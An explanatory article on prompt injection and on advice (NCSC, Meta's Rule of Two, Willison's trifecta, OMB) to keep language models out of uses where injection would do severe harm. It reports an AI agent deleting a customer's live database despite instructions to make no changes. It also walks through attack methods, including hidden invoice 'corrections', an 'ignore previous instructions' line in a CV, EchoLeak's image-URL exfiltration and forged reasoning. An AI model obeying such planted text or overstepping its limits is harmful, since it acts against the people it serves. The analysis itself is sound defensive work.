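# Advice to Keep Language Models out of Uses Where Prompt Injection Would Do Severe Harm

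## Prompt injection and the advice not to use language models

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model contains instructions that the model follows against the wishes of its operator or user. The attack was named in 2022, and no known method reliably prevents it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*). Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, similarly wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

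Most security advice on prompt injection recommends better protections. Some government agencies, market analysts and technology companies go further and advise against certain uses of language models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made an early argument in that direction in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He argued that engineers choose language models because they are easy to use and good at many things, even when a specialised system might do a particular job, such as monitoring traffic on video, with fewer security risks.

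### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what should come next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text until its predictions are good enough for it to answer questions, summarise reports and write software, but on its own it produces only text.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The developer describes the tools in the prompt. They might search an inbox, open a file, or make a payment. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This loop can run through many steps with nobody watching.

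A building company, for example, might use an AI agent as its accounts assistant. Every morning the agent reads suppliers' overnight emails, compares the invoices with the company's orders and pays the ones that are due. The emails are untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered. They are untrusted even if every supplier is honest, because anyone can write to the accounts inbox and a thief can take over a supplier's mailbox.

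### From inbox to payment

An attack on the accounts assistant could run like this:

1. The attacker writes to the company in the name of its timber yard and attaches an invoice for £4,200, which the company really does owe. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems, only the address of the inbox.
2. Under the invoice details the attacker adds a "correction". Because of a wrong date, last month's payment fell £380 short, and the shortfall must go separately to a different account. White letters on a white background keep this passage out of a clerk's sight.
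3. The assistant's email tool fetches the message. The whole text, correction included, lands in the same prompt as the company's own instructions.
4. The model requests a payment of £4,200 to the timber yard's usual account, which is correct, and then a payment of £380 to the attacker's.
5. The bank's software checks the assistant's credentials, finds them valid and sends both sums.
6. The log now shows an authorised user making two payments on a known supplier's invoice.

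The method in the invented email comes from a test case in *CoDeL* (2026), a paper on defending agents. In that case, a rent increase notice includes a request for a standing order of €1,350, which the attacker leaves intact. The attacker injects text that corrects one date and, based on that correction, claims €50 in arrears, to be paid as a one-off transfer. The agent does the genuine task first, so the theft looks like another routine banking step.

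Prompt injections can be crude or subtle. In one example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker plants text telling the agent to ignore its previous commands and pay a bill instead of making the transfer the user wanted. In another, the attacker only falsifies the total of a team dinner, so the agent sends the wrong amount to the right colleague. The second attack resembles ordinary invoice fraud, which also fools human clerks.

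These are all cases of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that someone asks the model to read, such as an email, web page or document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system.

The assistant could make payments from the company's account and the attacker could not, which makes the assistant what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who has compromised one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts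 and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate.

Developers can label the email as outside material and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This protection is unreliable because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts a continuation of the whole. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage when its label and its wording disagree. They found that the representation follows the wording, so text that sounds like the user's is represented as the user's. They also forged text in the style of a model's own reasoning, which got models to comply with harmful requests in 61% of attempts. The rate fell to 10% when another model rephrased the same arguments in a different style.

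### Likelihood and permissions

How much harm the building company should expect depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and on what the company lets the assistant do.

The usual measure of likelihood is the attack success rate, the share of prompt injection attempts in a test that make the system do what the attacker wants. It varies greatly with the attack. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload a file of secrets. A plain fake command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except one, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the command raised the rate to between 56 and 70% on every model. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, but a low rate covers only the attacks that were tested.

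The same caution applies to filters. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, includes a case similar to the accounts assistant. A user asks an agent to pay a December bill, and text inside the bill redirects the money to the attacker. A filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of the standard version of this attack to zero by removing a block of text that openly addressed the AI assistant. An attacker who knows about the filter will word the bill differently, so the benchmark also generates attacks that adapt to the defence.

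There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fraudulent site that posed as software documentation and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence. The company, which sells protection against such sites, built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox on 26 models, four of which paid. Google searched an archive of the public web for known injection patterns and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the attacks remained unsophisticated. Because the search covered only public pages, it would miss injections in private messages, such as an email written for one company's accounts department.

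Even a low success rate can lead to successful attacks when attackers can keep trying. Suppose 200 malicious emails reach the accounts assistant in a year and each has a 1% chance of working. The company should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 successful attacks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

With the same model and the same emails, the harm from those two successful attacks depends on what the assistant is permitted to do. An assistant that can only draft a list of payments for a clerk produces two wrong lines, which the clerk may or may not catch. One that can pay up to £500 per email loses at most £1,000, and one without a limit can empty the account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises organisations to design a system so that they can tolerate the worst it is permitted to do.

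An agent's permissions can be dangerous even when they don't involve money. eWeek reported that in an internal test of the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The email led the agent to send the chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user wanted. OpenAI then trained an updated version of the agent against attacks of this kind.

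An agent that can do more is a more valuable target, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges. A company that gives its assistant more permissions may therefore attract more injection attempts, as well as increasing the harm each successful one can do.

The building company can filter its email, cap payments and have a clerk confirm every new payee. Some attacks will still get through, perhaps because the clerk is busy and the correction looks plausible. The risk that remains after all chosen protections are in place is called the residual risk. The company may well accept it for a £500 payment. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the NCSC, that a system whose security cannot tolerate the residual risk may not be a good use for a language model.

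### Restrictions and mitigations

A use restriction is advice or a rule against using a language model for a given purpose or with given permissions. A mitigation leaves the use in place and tries to make it safer. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre publishes a typical list of mitigations: marking outside text as data to analyse, giving the model access only to what it needs, filtering incoming content, having a person approve high-risk actions and keeping logs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, assumes they will deploy agents. It tells security teams to check who an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted limits, since a valid credential does not show which actions are authorised.

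The two kinds of advice overlap. A company that strictly limits the assistant to the access it needs may decide that the assistant doesn't need to be able to make payments. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the organisation gives anything up. If the assistant still pays suppliers on its own after the company follows the advice, the advice was a mitigation.

Restrictions take four forms, and each would treat the accounts assistant differently.

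The bluntest form of this advice is to ban a product. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, has told companies to block AI browsers. These are web browsers with a built-in language model that can read pages and act on them for the user. An IT department can enforce such a ban by blocking the software. But the ban also prevents harmless uses of the product, and the same functions may be available in another product that nobody has blocked. For example, staff could switch from a banned accounts assistant to a competitor's.

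A ban on using language models for a particular purpose applies to every product. For example, joint government guidance advises against using them to make safety decisions in operational technology. This term covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as power plants and waterworks. For the building company, a similar rule might be that no language model decides whom to pay. Someone then has to judge whether the model has made the decision if it prepares a recommendation and a clerk approves it in two seconds.

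A rule can forbid a combination of permissions while allowing each one by itself. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The accounts assistant has all three. It would comply if a clerk typed in the invoice details, so that no supplier's text reached the model, or if it could read the emails but not pay or send anything.

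The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This rules out all other tasks without having to list them, and puts the burden of justifying a use on whoever wants the agent. Sorting invoices into folders might qualify, but paying them would be hard to defend as low-risk, at least without a tight cap on payments. The limit depends on what counts as low-risk, and the person who decides that is often the one who wants to use the agent.

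### Guidance, policy, contract and law

Most of this advice, whether from an agency or an analyst, is voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on agents carries a disclaimer that the material is general and no substitute for legal advice, and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency and a co-author, released the document as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet". According to TechNation, the acting director of CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, said only that the agency "encourages" developers, vendors and operators to review the guide.

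An internal policy is a rule that an organisation makes for its own staff. If the building company's finance director forbids anyone to connect an AI agent to the bank, an employee who does so can face discipline, but a competitor remains free to do it. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, recommends that organisations adopt acceptable use policies for AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Organisations often adopt such policies after their staff have already begun using the tools. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of American states and territories, 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

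A contract term binds the parties who agree to it. The company's bank could make it a condition of the account that no AI agent initiates payments, and the company could face a claim for damages if it broke that condition. Its insurer could refuse to cover losses that an agent causes, which would leave the company to bear the loss of the stolen £380. A law applies to everyone within its scope, even without their agreement, and a court or regulator can impose its penalties.

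"Use agents only for low-risk tasks" is a recommendation when six agencies publish it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. It becomes enforceable once an employer copies it into the staff rules or an insurer writes it into a policy.

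## The UK advice to reject a use that cannot tolerate the remaining risk

The UK's advice against unsuitable uses is a single sentence in a blog post the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after protection, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). The advice applies to any product in any industry. The rest of the post explains the reasons for it and describes some ways to reduce the risk.

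### The argument

David C starts with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the building company's website lets customers look up an order by surname, and its software pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. An attacker types a surname followed by a command of their own, and the database runs both commands. Developers can fully prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately. The database then treats the surname only as something to look up, even if it contains a command.

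His first premise is that language models have no equivalent. They receive instructions and data as one run of text, and he writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two.

The second premise is that protections can therefore only reduce the risk. David C sees training, labelling and detection as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

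He writes in one place that it is "very possible" developers will never fully solve the problem, and in another that no product can. The weaker claim is enough to support his advice, because a company deciding whether to connect a model to its bank account only needs to know that no complete remedy exists today.

The premise is true of the model, but the software around the model can enforce a boundary. If the accounts assistant has no payment tool, an email cannot make it send a payment. David C accepts this, and his main design advice is to put "deterministic" safeguards (ordinary software applying fixed rules) around the model's actions instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

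The third premise is that some systems cannot tolerate the risk that remains. David C names no such system, but the accounts assistant could be an example. Suppose better protection cuts the success rate of the 200 malicious emails it receives a year from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success in a year then falls from about 87% to about 18%. If each success costs £500, the expected loss is £100 a year, which the company will hardly notice. If a single success can empty the account, the company still runs about an 18% risk of that every year.

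It follows that the company should give something up. That could be the language model, or it could be just the payment tool.

David C's worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old. By the time attacks peaked around 2010, SQL was a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves, and habits improved only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen as companies put generative AI into most of their applications. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reported an earlier warning from the agency that made the same comparison and concerned connecting language models to other services. David C now calls the comparison dangerous, because security staff who know SQL injection may expect an equally complete fix.

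### Assuming the attacker has the tools

The first of his two practical rules is to assess the worst case. When a model can use tools, he writes, prompt injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to them. Whoever assesses the system should therefore consider what a criminal could do with those tools, regardless of what the model is supposed to do.

His example of prompt injection is a recruitment system. A recruiter asks a model to score each CV against the requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model can only show the recruiter a score, the worst a candidate can do is choose their own score. The recruiter then wastes an hour interviewing an unsuitable candidate, which most employers could tolerate.

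If the employer also gave the model a tool that opens any file in the applicant database and another that sends email, a candidate could use prompt injection to make the model collect the other applicants' home addresses and send them all rejection letters. The model's job would still be to score CVs, but the employer would have to consider whether it could tolerate a data breach.

The accounts assistant's £500 limit applies to each email, so a criminal could get around it by sending many. Two hundred emails would bring in £100,000. The rule therefore excludes an unlimited payment tool for any company that could not survive losing all the money in its account, and it may exclude the £500 version too. A monthly limit set at the bank would cap each month's losses however many emails arrived.

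A filter or a better-trained model makes an attack less likely to work, but it doesn't change the worst case, which assumes the criminal has already got past both. A bank limit does reduce the worst case, as does software that refuses any account number the company has not already approved. That software would have stopped the £380 payment.

Approval by a clerk is harder to classify, because the software can hold every payment until someone clicks but can't make that person read the invoice. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in a 2022 blog post, wrote in 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not lead to safe behaviour.

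A company can't decide whether to reject a use from its worst case alone. Almost any assistant that can send email could send something ruinous, as the resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas showed. A company that refused every system with a terrible worst case, however unlikely, would also refuse most ordinary software.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

The second rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. David C calls it "attractively simple" and applies it to email. A model reading a random outsider's email should not have access to privileged tools, because nobody would give that outsider access to them.

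This is close to the usual remedy for a confused deputy. A developer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out before it uses its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a passage by its wording, which suggests why they are bad at this check. Under the Willison and Bista rule, the surrounding software removes the model's privileges as soon as the outsider's text enters the prompt, so the model doesn't have to make the check.

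The timber yard is allowed to send the building company an invoice and ask when it will be paid, but not to make payments from the company's account. An assistant that has read the timber yard's email is therefore not allowed to make payments either, even of £1, so a spending limit that satisfies the worst-case rule would not make such payments acceptable. The assistant could still copy the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary software could then match them to an order and pay the account already on file, which is similar to the published design methods that separate content from actions.

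The rule also limits what the assistant can read. The timber yard has no right to see what the company pays a rival supplier, so on a strict reading the assistant should have access only to the timber yard's own orders while it handles the yard's email.

The consequences are worse for the CV screener, because its purpose was to score candidates. A candidate may submit a CV but has no right to grade it, so a model that has read the CV should not produce a score that decides anything. The model could still put qualifications and dates into a table, since the candidate could have typed them into an online form. It could also suggest a score, provided the recruiter gave it no more weight than the candidate's own claim to be ideal for the job. It should not rank ten CVs in one prompt, because hidden text in one could push the other nine down.

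The two rules conflict over the simplest CV screener. An employer that looks only at the worst case can accept the score, but the privilege rule doesn't allow it. David C doesn't say which rule should take precedence. It would make sense to start from the privilege rule, which needs no estimate of harm, and to allow an exception when someone can show that the worst case would do little harm.

The privilege rule is simple to apply only when the system can identify who wrote each part of the text. An email from the finance director may quote a supplier's message, and a web page may include advertisements and readers' comments. The model should then have the privileges of the least trusted author, and software has to identify that author. It will misidentify the author if a thief has taken over the finance director's mailbox.

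The restriction also has to continue after the agent reads the supplier's text. That text stays in the prompt during the agent's next steps, and if the agent saves a note based on it, the note can influence a later session. The company can safely restore the privileges only when the agent restarts without the text or the note.

### Who decides what is tolerable

David C mentions "those owning the risk" but doesn't say who they should be or how they should measure the risk a system can tolerate. At the building company, the finance director might accept losing £1,000 a year and the owner might refuse. They could at least argue about it, since the money is the company's.

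The CV screener is a harder case because the employer doesn't bear all of the harm. The employer saves many hours of reading and can honestly say that it tolerates the risk, but a good candidate may, without ever finding out, lose an interview to someone who hid a line of text in their CV.

The NCSC has since said that it expects organisations to judge the risk for themselves. In a May 2026 post, reprinted by New Business, it told them to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who approves its access and who can stop it. Its interim advice of August 2026 tells them to identify "the level of risk you are prepared to accept", according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Neither account includes a way to measure that level.

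The agency has begun working on how to measure risk in its own field. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating how risky it is to automate a given defensive action. The actions with the lowest risk often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that more research was needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. A building company would probably find it no easier to prove this about automating its invoices.

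The wording is also weaker than the argument behind it. The advice says only that such a use "may not be a good use case", but a risk that a system cannot tolerate is surely a reason not to run the system. The sentence is vague enough that a cautious security officer and a salesperson can both quote it in their favour. Because it comes from a blog post, an auditor cannot fail anyone for ignoring it. David C aligns his list of protective steps with a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, but the sentence about unsuitable uses is not on that list.

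The caution has some merit, because David C was writing for security professionals in every kind of organisation and could not know how much risk each could tolerate. "May not" also allows for a company that keeps the model but removes the tool. He could have covered that case more firmly by advising organisations to change the design or abandon the use.

### The comparison with employees

A clerk can also fall for the timber yard's false correction, yet companies still let clerks pay invoices. If a language model is unfit to have permission to make payments because it can be deceived, people seem unfit too.

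David C's post partly answers this by saying that a model doesn't understand text the way a person does. The NCSC's August advice similarly warns that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" (quoted in Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). This is true but incomplete, because a model can lack common sense and still make fewer mistakes than a tired clerk with ninety invoices to process before lunch.

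The better reply is that a model's mistakes are easier to repeat. Suppose that 1,000 companies each employ a clerk, and that a fraudulent email has a 1% chance of fooling each clerk. A fraudster who writes to all 1,000 should expect about ten payments. Now suppose that the companies all use the same model, and that 1% of fraudulent emails also fool it. The fraudster can buy access to that model, try hundreds of wordings in private and send only the best one. If that wording works 60% of the time, about 600 companies will pay.

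Those figures are invented, and real companies would have different instructions and tools, which would make some of the attacks fail. But the example shows why an equal average error rate doesn't mean an equal risk. It also shows a limit of monitoring for failed tool calls, which David C recommends because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. If the attacker refines it on their own account, the victim's logs will show only the version that works.

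Speed makes this worse. The NCSC's May 2026 post lists, among the added risks of agents, actions that happen faster than people can meaningfully review. A clerk who hears about one odd invoice may start calling suppliers, but the assistant will keep paying until somebody notices and changes its settings.

David C never proposed a flat ban on giving language models payment permissions, though the objection would succeed against one. Companies also restrict what their clerks can do. They set spending limits, ask for a second signature on new payees, and have one person enter an invoice and another approve it. An auditor would object if a clerk who read strangers' emails all day could empty the account alone. If a model is like an employee, it is like that clerk and should have very limited permissions.

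The NCSC itself sometimes compares an agent to a human user. According to Turner, its August advice warned readers that an agent is not human, but also told them to treat an agent's activity in much the same way as a user's and to include it in their security monitoring.

### Later advice and its reception

The agency's language became firmer in May 2026, when it summarised the guidance on agents it had written with partner agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the instruction to "never grant an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems". The agency also said that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

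"Never" rules out less than "may not", despite being stronger, because few companies would knowingly give an agent unrestricted access to anything important. The accounts assistant, with one mailbox and one payment tool, would arguably pass. In the same post, the NCSC also told organisations to consider whether they need AI at all, or whether they could simplify the process, drop it, or automate it in a less risky way. This milder advice may exclude more uses in practice. For example, the building company could ask its suppliers to submit invoices through a form, leaving no emails for a model to misread.

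The interim advice, which the NCSC published on 20 August 2026 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, was softer on this point than the December advice. In December, David C wrote that a system might be a bad use for a language model if the risk remaining after protection exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. Turner reports that the August advice is to add safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that sort content or actions into safe and unsafe), where the consequences of failure exceed the organisation's tolerance. The two are compatible, because the August advice is about whether to add more protection, not about the risk left afterwards. But Turner mentions no instruction for an organisation that has added all the safeguards it can and still faces more risk than it can tolerate.

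The August advice also responded to a different danger, after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had authorised. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement about such incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. The advice therefore concentrates on containment. It says organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with controlled connections, and should be able to halt them immediately.

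These measures would do little to protect the building company. Even in a sandbox, the accounts assistant needs its connections to the mailbox and the bank, and the £380 leaves through the bank connection. Having a person approve each payment would help more, and the August advice recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses. Willison still worries more about prompt injection than about agents that do damage by accident.

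In August the NCSC called its advice temporary and said it was working on formal guidance to replace it. The NCSC could use that guidance to restore the December sentence, preferably without the "may".

The trade press treated the December post mainly as news about the attack. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* both opened with the mistaken comparison to SQL injection. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* put doubts about a fix in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* came closest to the practical advice, opening on reducing the impact of attacks. None of the four led with the suggestion that some uses are unsuitable.

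Practitioners who commented on the August advice were also thinking about how to deploy agents. Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security software company Checkmarx, told Professional Security that the NCSC was asking the right question, which was "not whether to use agentic AI" but how much autonomy each use had earned. His company builds agents, so he has an interest in that reading. He describes the August advice fairly, but in December the question had been whether to use a language model at all in the systems with the least tolerance for the remaining risk.

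*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, covered the August advice alongside an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. It described human vigilance as more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable, and recommended updating staff training. David C, by contrast, had put the technical limits first. At the building company, vigilance would depend on the clerk who approves payments in two seconds.

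## Which permissions count as high-impact: Meta's Rule of Two and other tests

A high-impact permission, such as permission to make payments, delete records or change equipment settings, is one whose misuse could cause serious or irreversible harm. Some published tests for identifying these permissions are based on dangerous combinations of permissions, whatever the amount at stake. Others try to rank actions or decisions by the harm they could do.

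### The lethal trifecta

The simplest test covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker could then hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. The theft requires all three, so removing any one prevents it, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads.

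Researchers had by then demonstrated this kind of theft on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the channel that carried the stolen data out. But vendors can't do this for users who connect tools from different sources themselves. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also open the user's private code and publish proposed changes that revealed that code. Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. He dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate isn't good enough in web security.

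In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had all three parts of the trifecta. It could read a user's emails and any file the user could open. Researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could use it to steal a company's confidential data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an employee received an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but included instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the address and the details in it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

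Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but it could communicate externally through the software that displayed its answers. Someone who checked only its list of tools might have missed this route. Anyone applying the trifecta has to check the whole system for such routes, which are easy to overlook.

Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep external messages out of Copilot in certain contexts. Such an option is a use restriction, because a company that chooses it gives up some of Copilot's usefulness to remove one part of the trifecta.

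The trifecta does not cover the attack on the accounts assistant, in which the thief takes £380 but no data. Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that prompt injection can do "even nastier" things than steal data, and he welcomed a rule from Meta that covered them.

### The Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, drawing on the trifecta and a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Meta intends the rule to apply "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Until then, an agent "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session".

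- Property A is that the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- Property B is that it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- Property C is that it "can change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something that outlasts the conversation, such as a file, a setting or a bank balance.

An agent that needs all three "should not be permitted to operate autonomously". At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

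The rule applies "within a session", so an agent may start again with an empty prompt. In some cases it may also exchange one property for another partway through. Meta's example is an agent that searches the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens those systems. It may bring a hidden instruction from the web, but by then it can't send anything out. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent could communicate again, the attacker would have the full chain from untrusted input through sensitive data to an external action.

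Meta also describes a travel assistant that reads the web (A) and holds the user's private information (B). A person must confirm each booking or deposit, and the assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. If the web address restriction also covered images, it would have blocked the route that EchoLeak used.

The table applies both rules to six configurations. The accounts assistant in it can read suppliers' emails and make payments but can't send email.

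| Configuration | Lethal trifecta | Properties under the Rule of Two | May it run unsupervised under the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts assistant | Barely: a payment reference could carry a little data out | A, B, C | No |
| Read-only summariser that shows a clerk the same inbox as plain text | No: it has no way out | A, B | Yes |
| Coding agent that reads only code by the company's own staff and can change live systems | No: it reads no untrusted content | B, C | Yes |
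| Coding agent that also reads bug reports from the public and posts replies | Yes | A, B, C | No |
| Web researcher in a browser with no saved logins | No: it has no private data | A, C | Yes |
| Agent that reads public weather pages and sets the heating in a care home | No: it has no private data | A and C, plus B if the heating is a "sensitive system" | Only if the heating is not a "sensitive system" |

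The two rules differ most clearly on the accounts assistant. A payment reference can hold only a few characters of stolen data, so a developer who checked only for the trifecta might approve the assistant. Under the Rule of Two, the payment itself counts as a change of state, so the assistant needs supervision. The second coding agent fails both tests, but Willison would have the user break up the combination, while Meta would let a supervised agent keep it.

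The summariser passes both tests only while it shows plain text. If its window also loads images from the web, data can leak through the image requests, as it could with Copilot.

### Power to change things without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected to that label for A and C, writing that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He regretted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

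Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. He said an agent without B can still change things, "but not with any systems that matter". It might work in a closed test environment, for example. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk" on the diagram but did not change the wording of the three properties.

The reply covers the care home case if the developer follows it. Suppose an attacker plants text on a weather page that makes the agent turn the heating off on a January night. The attacker needed no private data, but the heating clearly matters, so on Ayzenberg's reading the agent has all three properties and may not run unsupervised.

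The developer gets the right answer only by first deciding that heating matters, which is the main decision the rule was supposed to help with. On this reading, any agent that can change something important has both B and C, so the Rule of Two amounts to a ban on combining untrusted input with the power to change important things. "Sensitive" is about as open to interpretation as "low-risk" in the Australian-led guidance on agents. The diagram's examples of B are private user data, company secrets, production settings, source code and other sensitive data, and a developer who went by them might well approve the care home agent.

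Ayzenberg also specified that he meant systems that matter to the security of the agent's user, which leaves out harm to other people. The web researcher in the table can't lose anything of its user's, but it can fill in forms, so an attacker could make it submit thousands of false complaints about a restaurant.

Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although nobody had attacked the agent and the customer had told it to make no changes without permission. An agent that reads only trusted instructions and can change live systems has properties B and C, so the Rule of Two lets it run unsupervised.

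Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident offline to test its reported cause, which was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their runs. They did so in none of 15 runs when the agent's tests used a temporary database instead. Across 72 reported incidents with real-world harm, the researchers found no attacker in 62.

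That count comes from public reports, and it may understate prompt injection because a company is more likely to notice losing its database than losing a few documents to a hidden instruction. Even so, the count is a good reason not to treat passing the Rule of Two as permission to connect an agent to any system at all. The separate database did more to guard against Replit's scenario than any check on who wrote the agent's input could have.

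### High-impact AI in the US government

Federal agencies in the United States use a test based on consequences. It comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget that also goes by its number, M-25-21. An AI system is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

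- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include moving industrial equipment that could cause significant injury, diagnosing patients, deciding who receives benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a particular use in one of these categories isn't high-impact has to explain why in writing.

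For high-impact uses, agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. It must also stop if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". David C's advice about unsuitable uses is similar, but OMB's version binds federal agencies, except in their national security systems.

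Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis". OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, interprets the term in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Under its interpretation, an AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work. A recruiter who reads each CV before looking at the model's score would probably meet this standard, but one who interviews the ten highest scorers without opening the other CVs would not.

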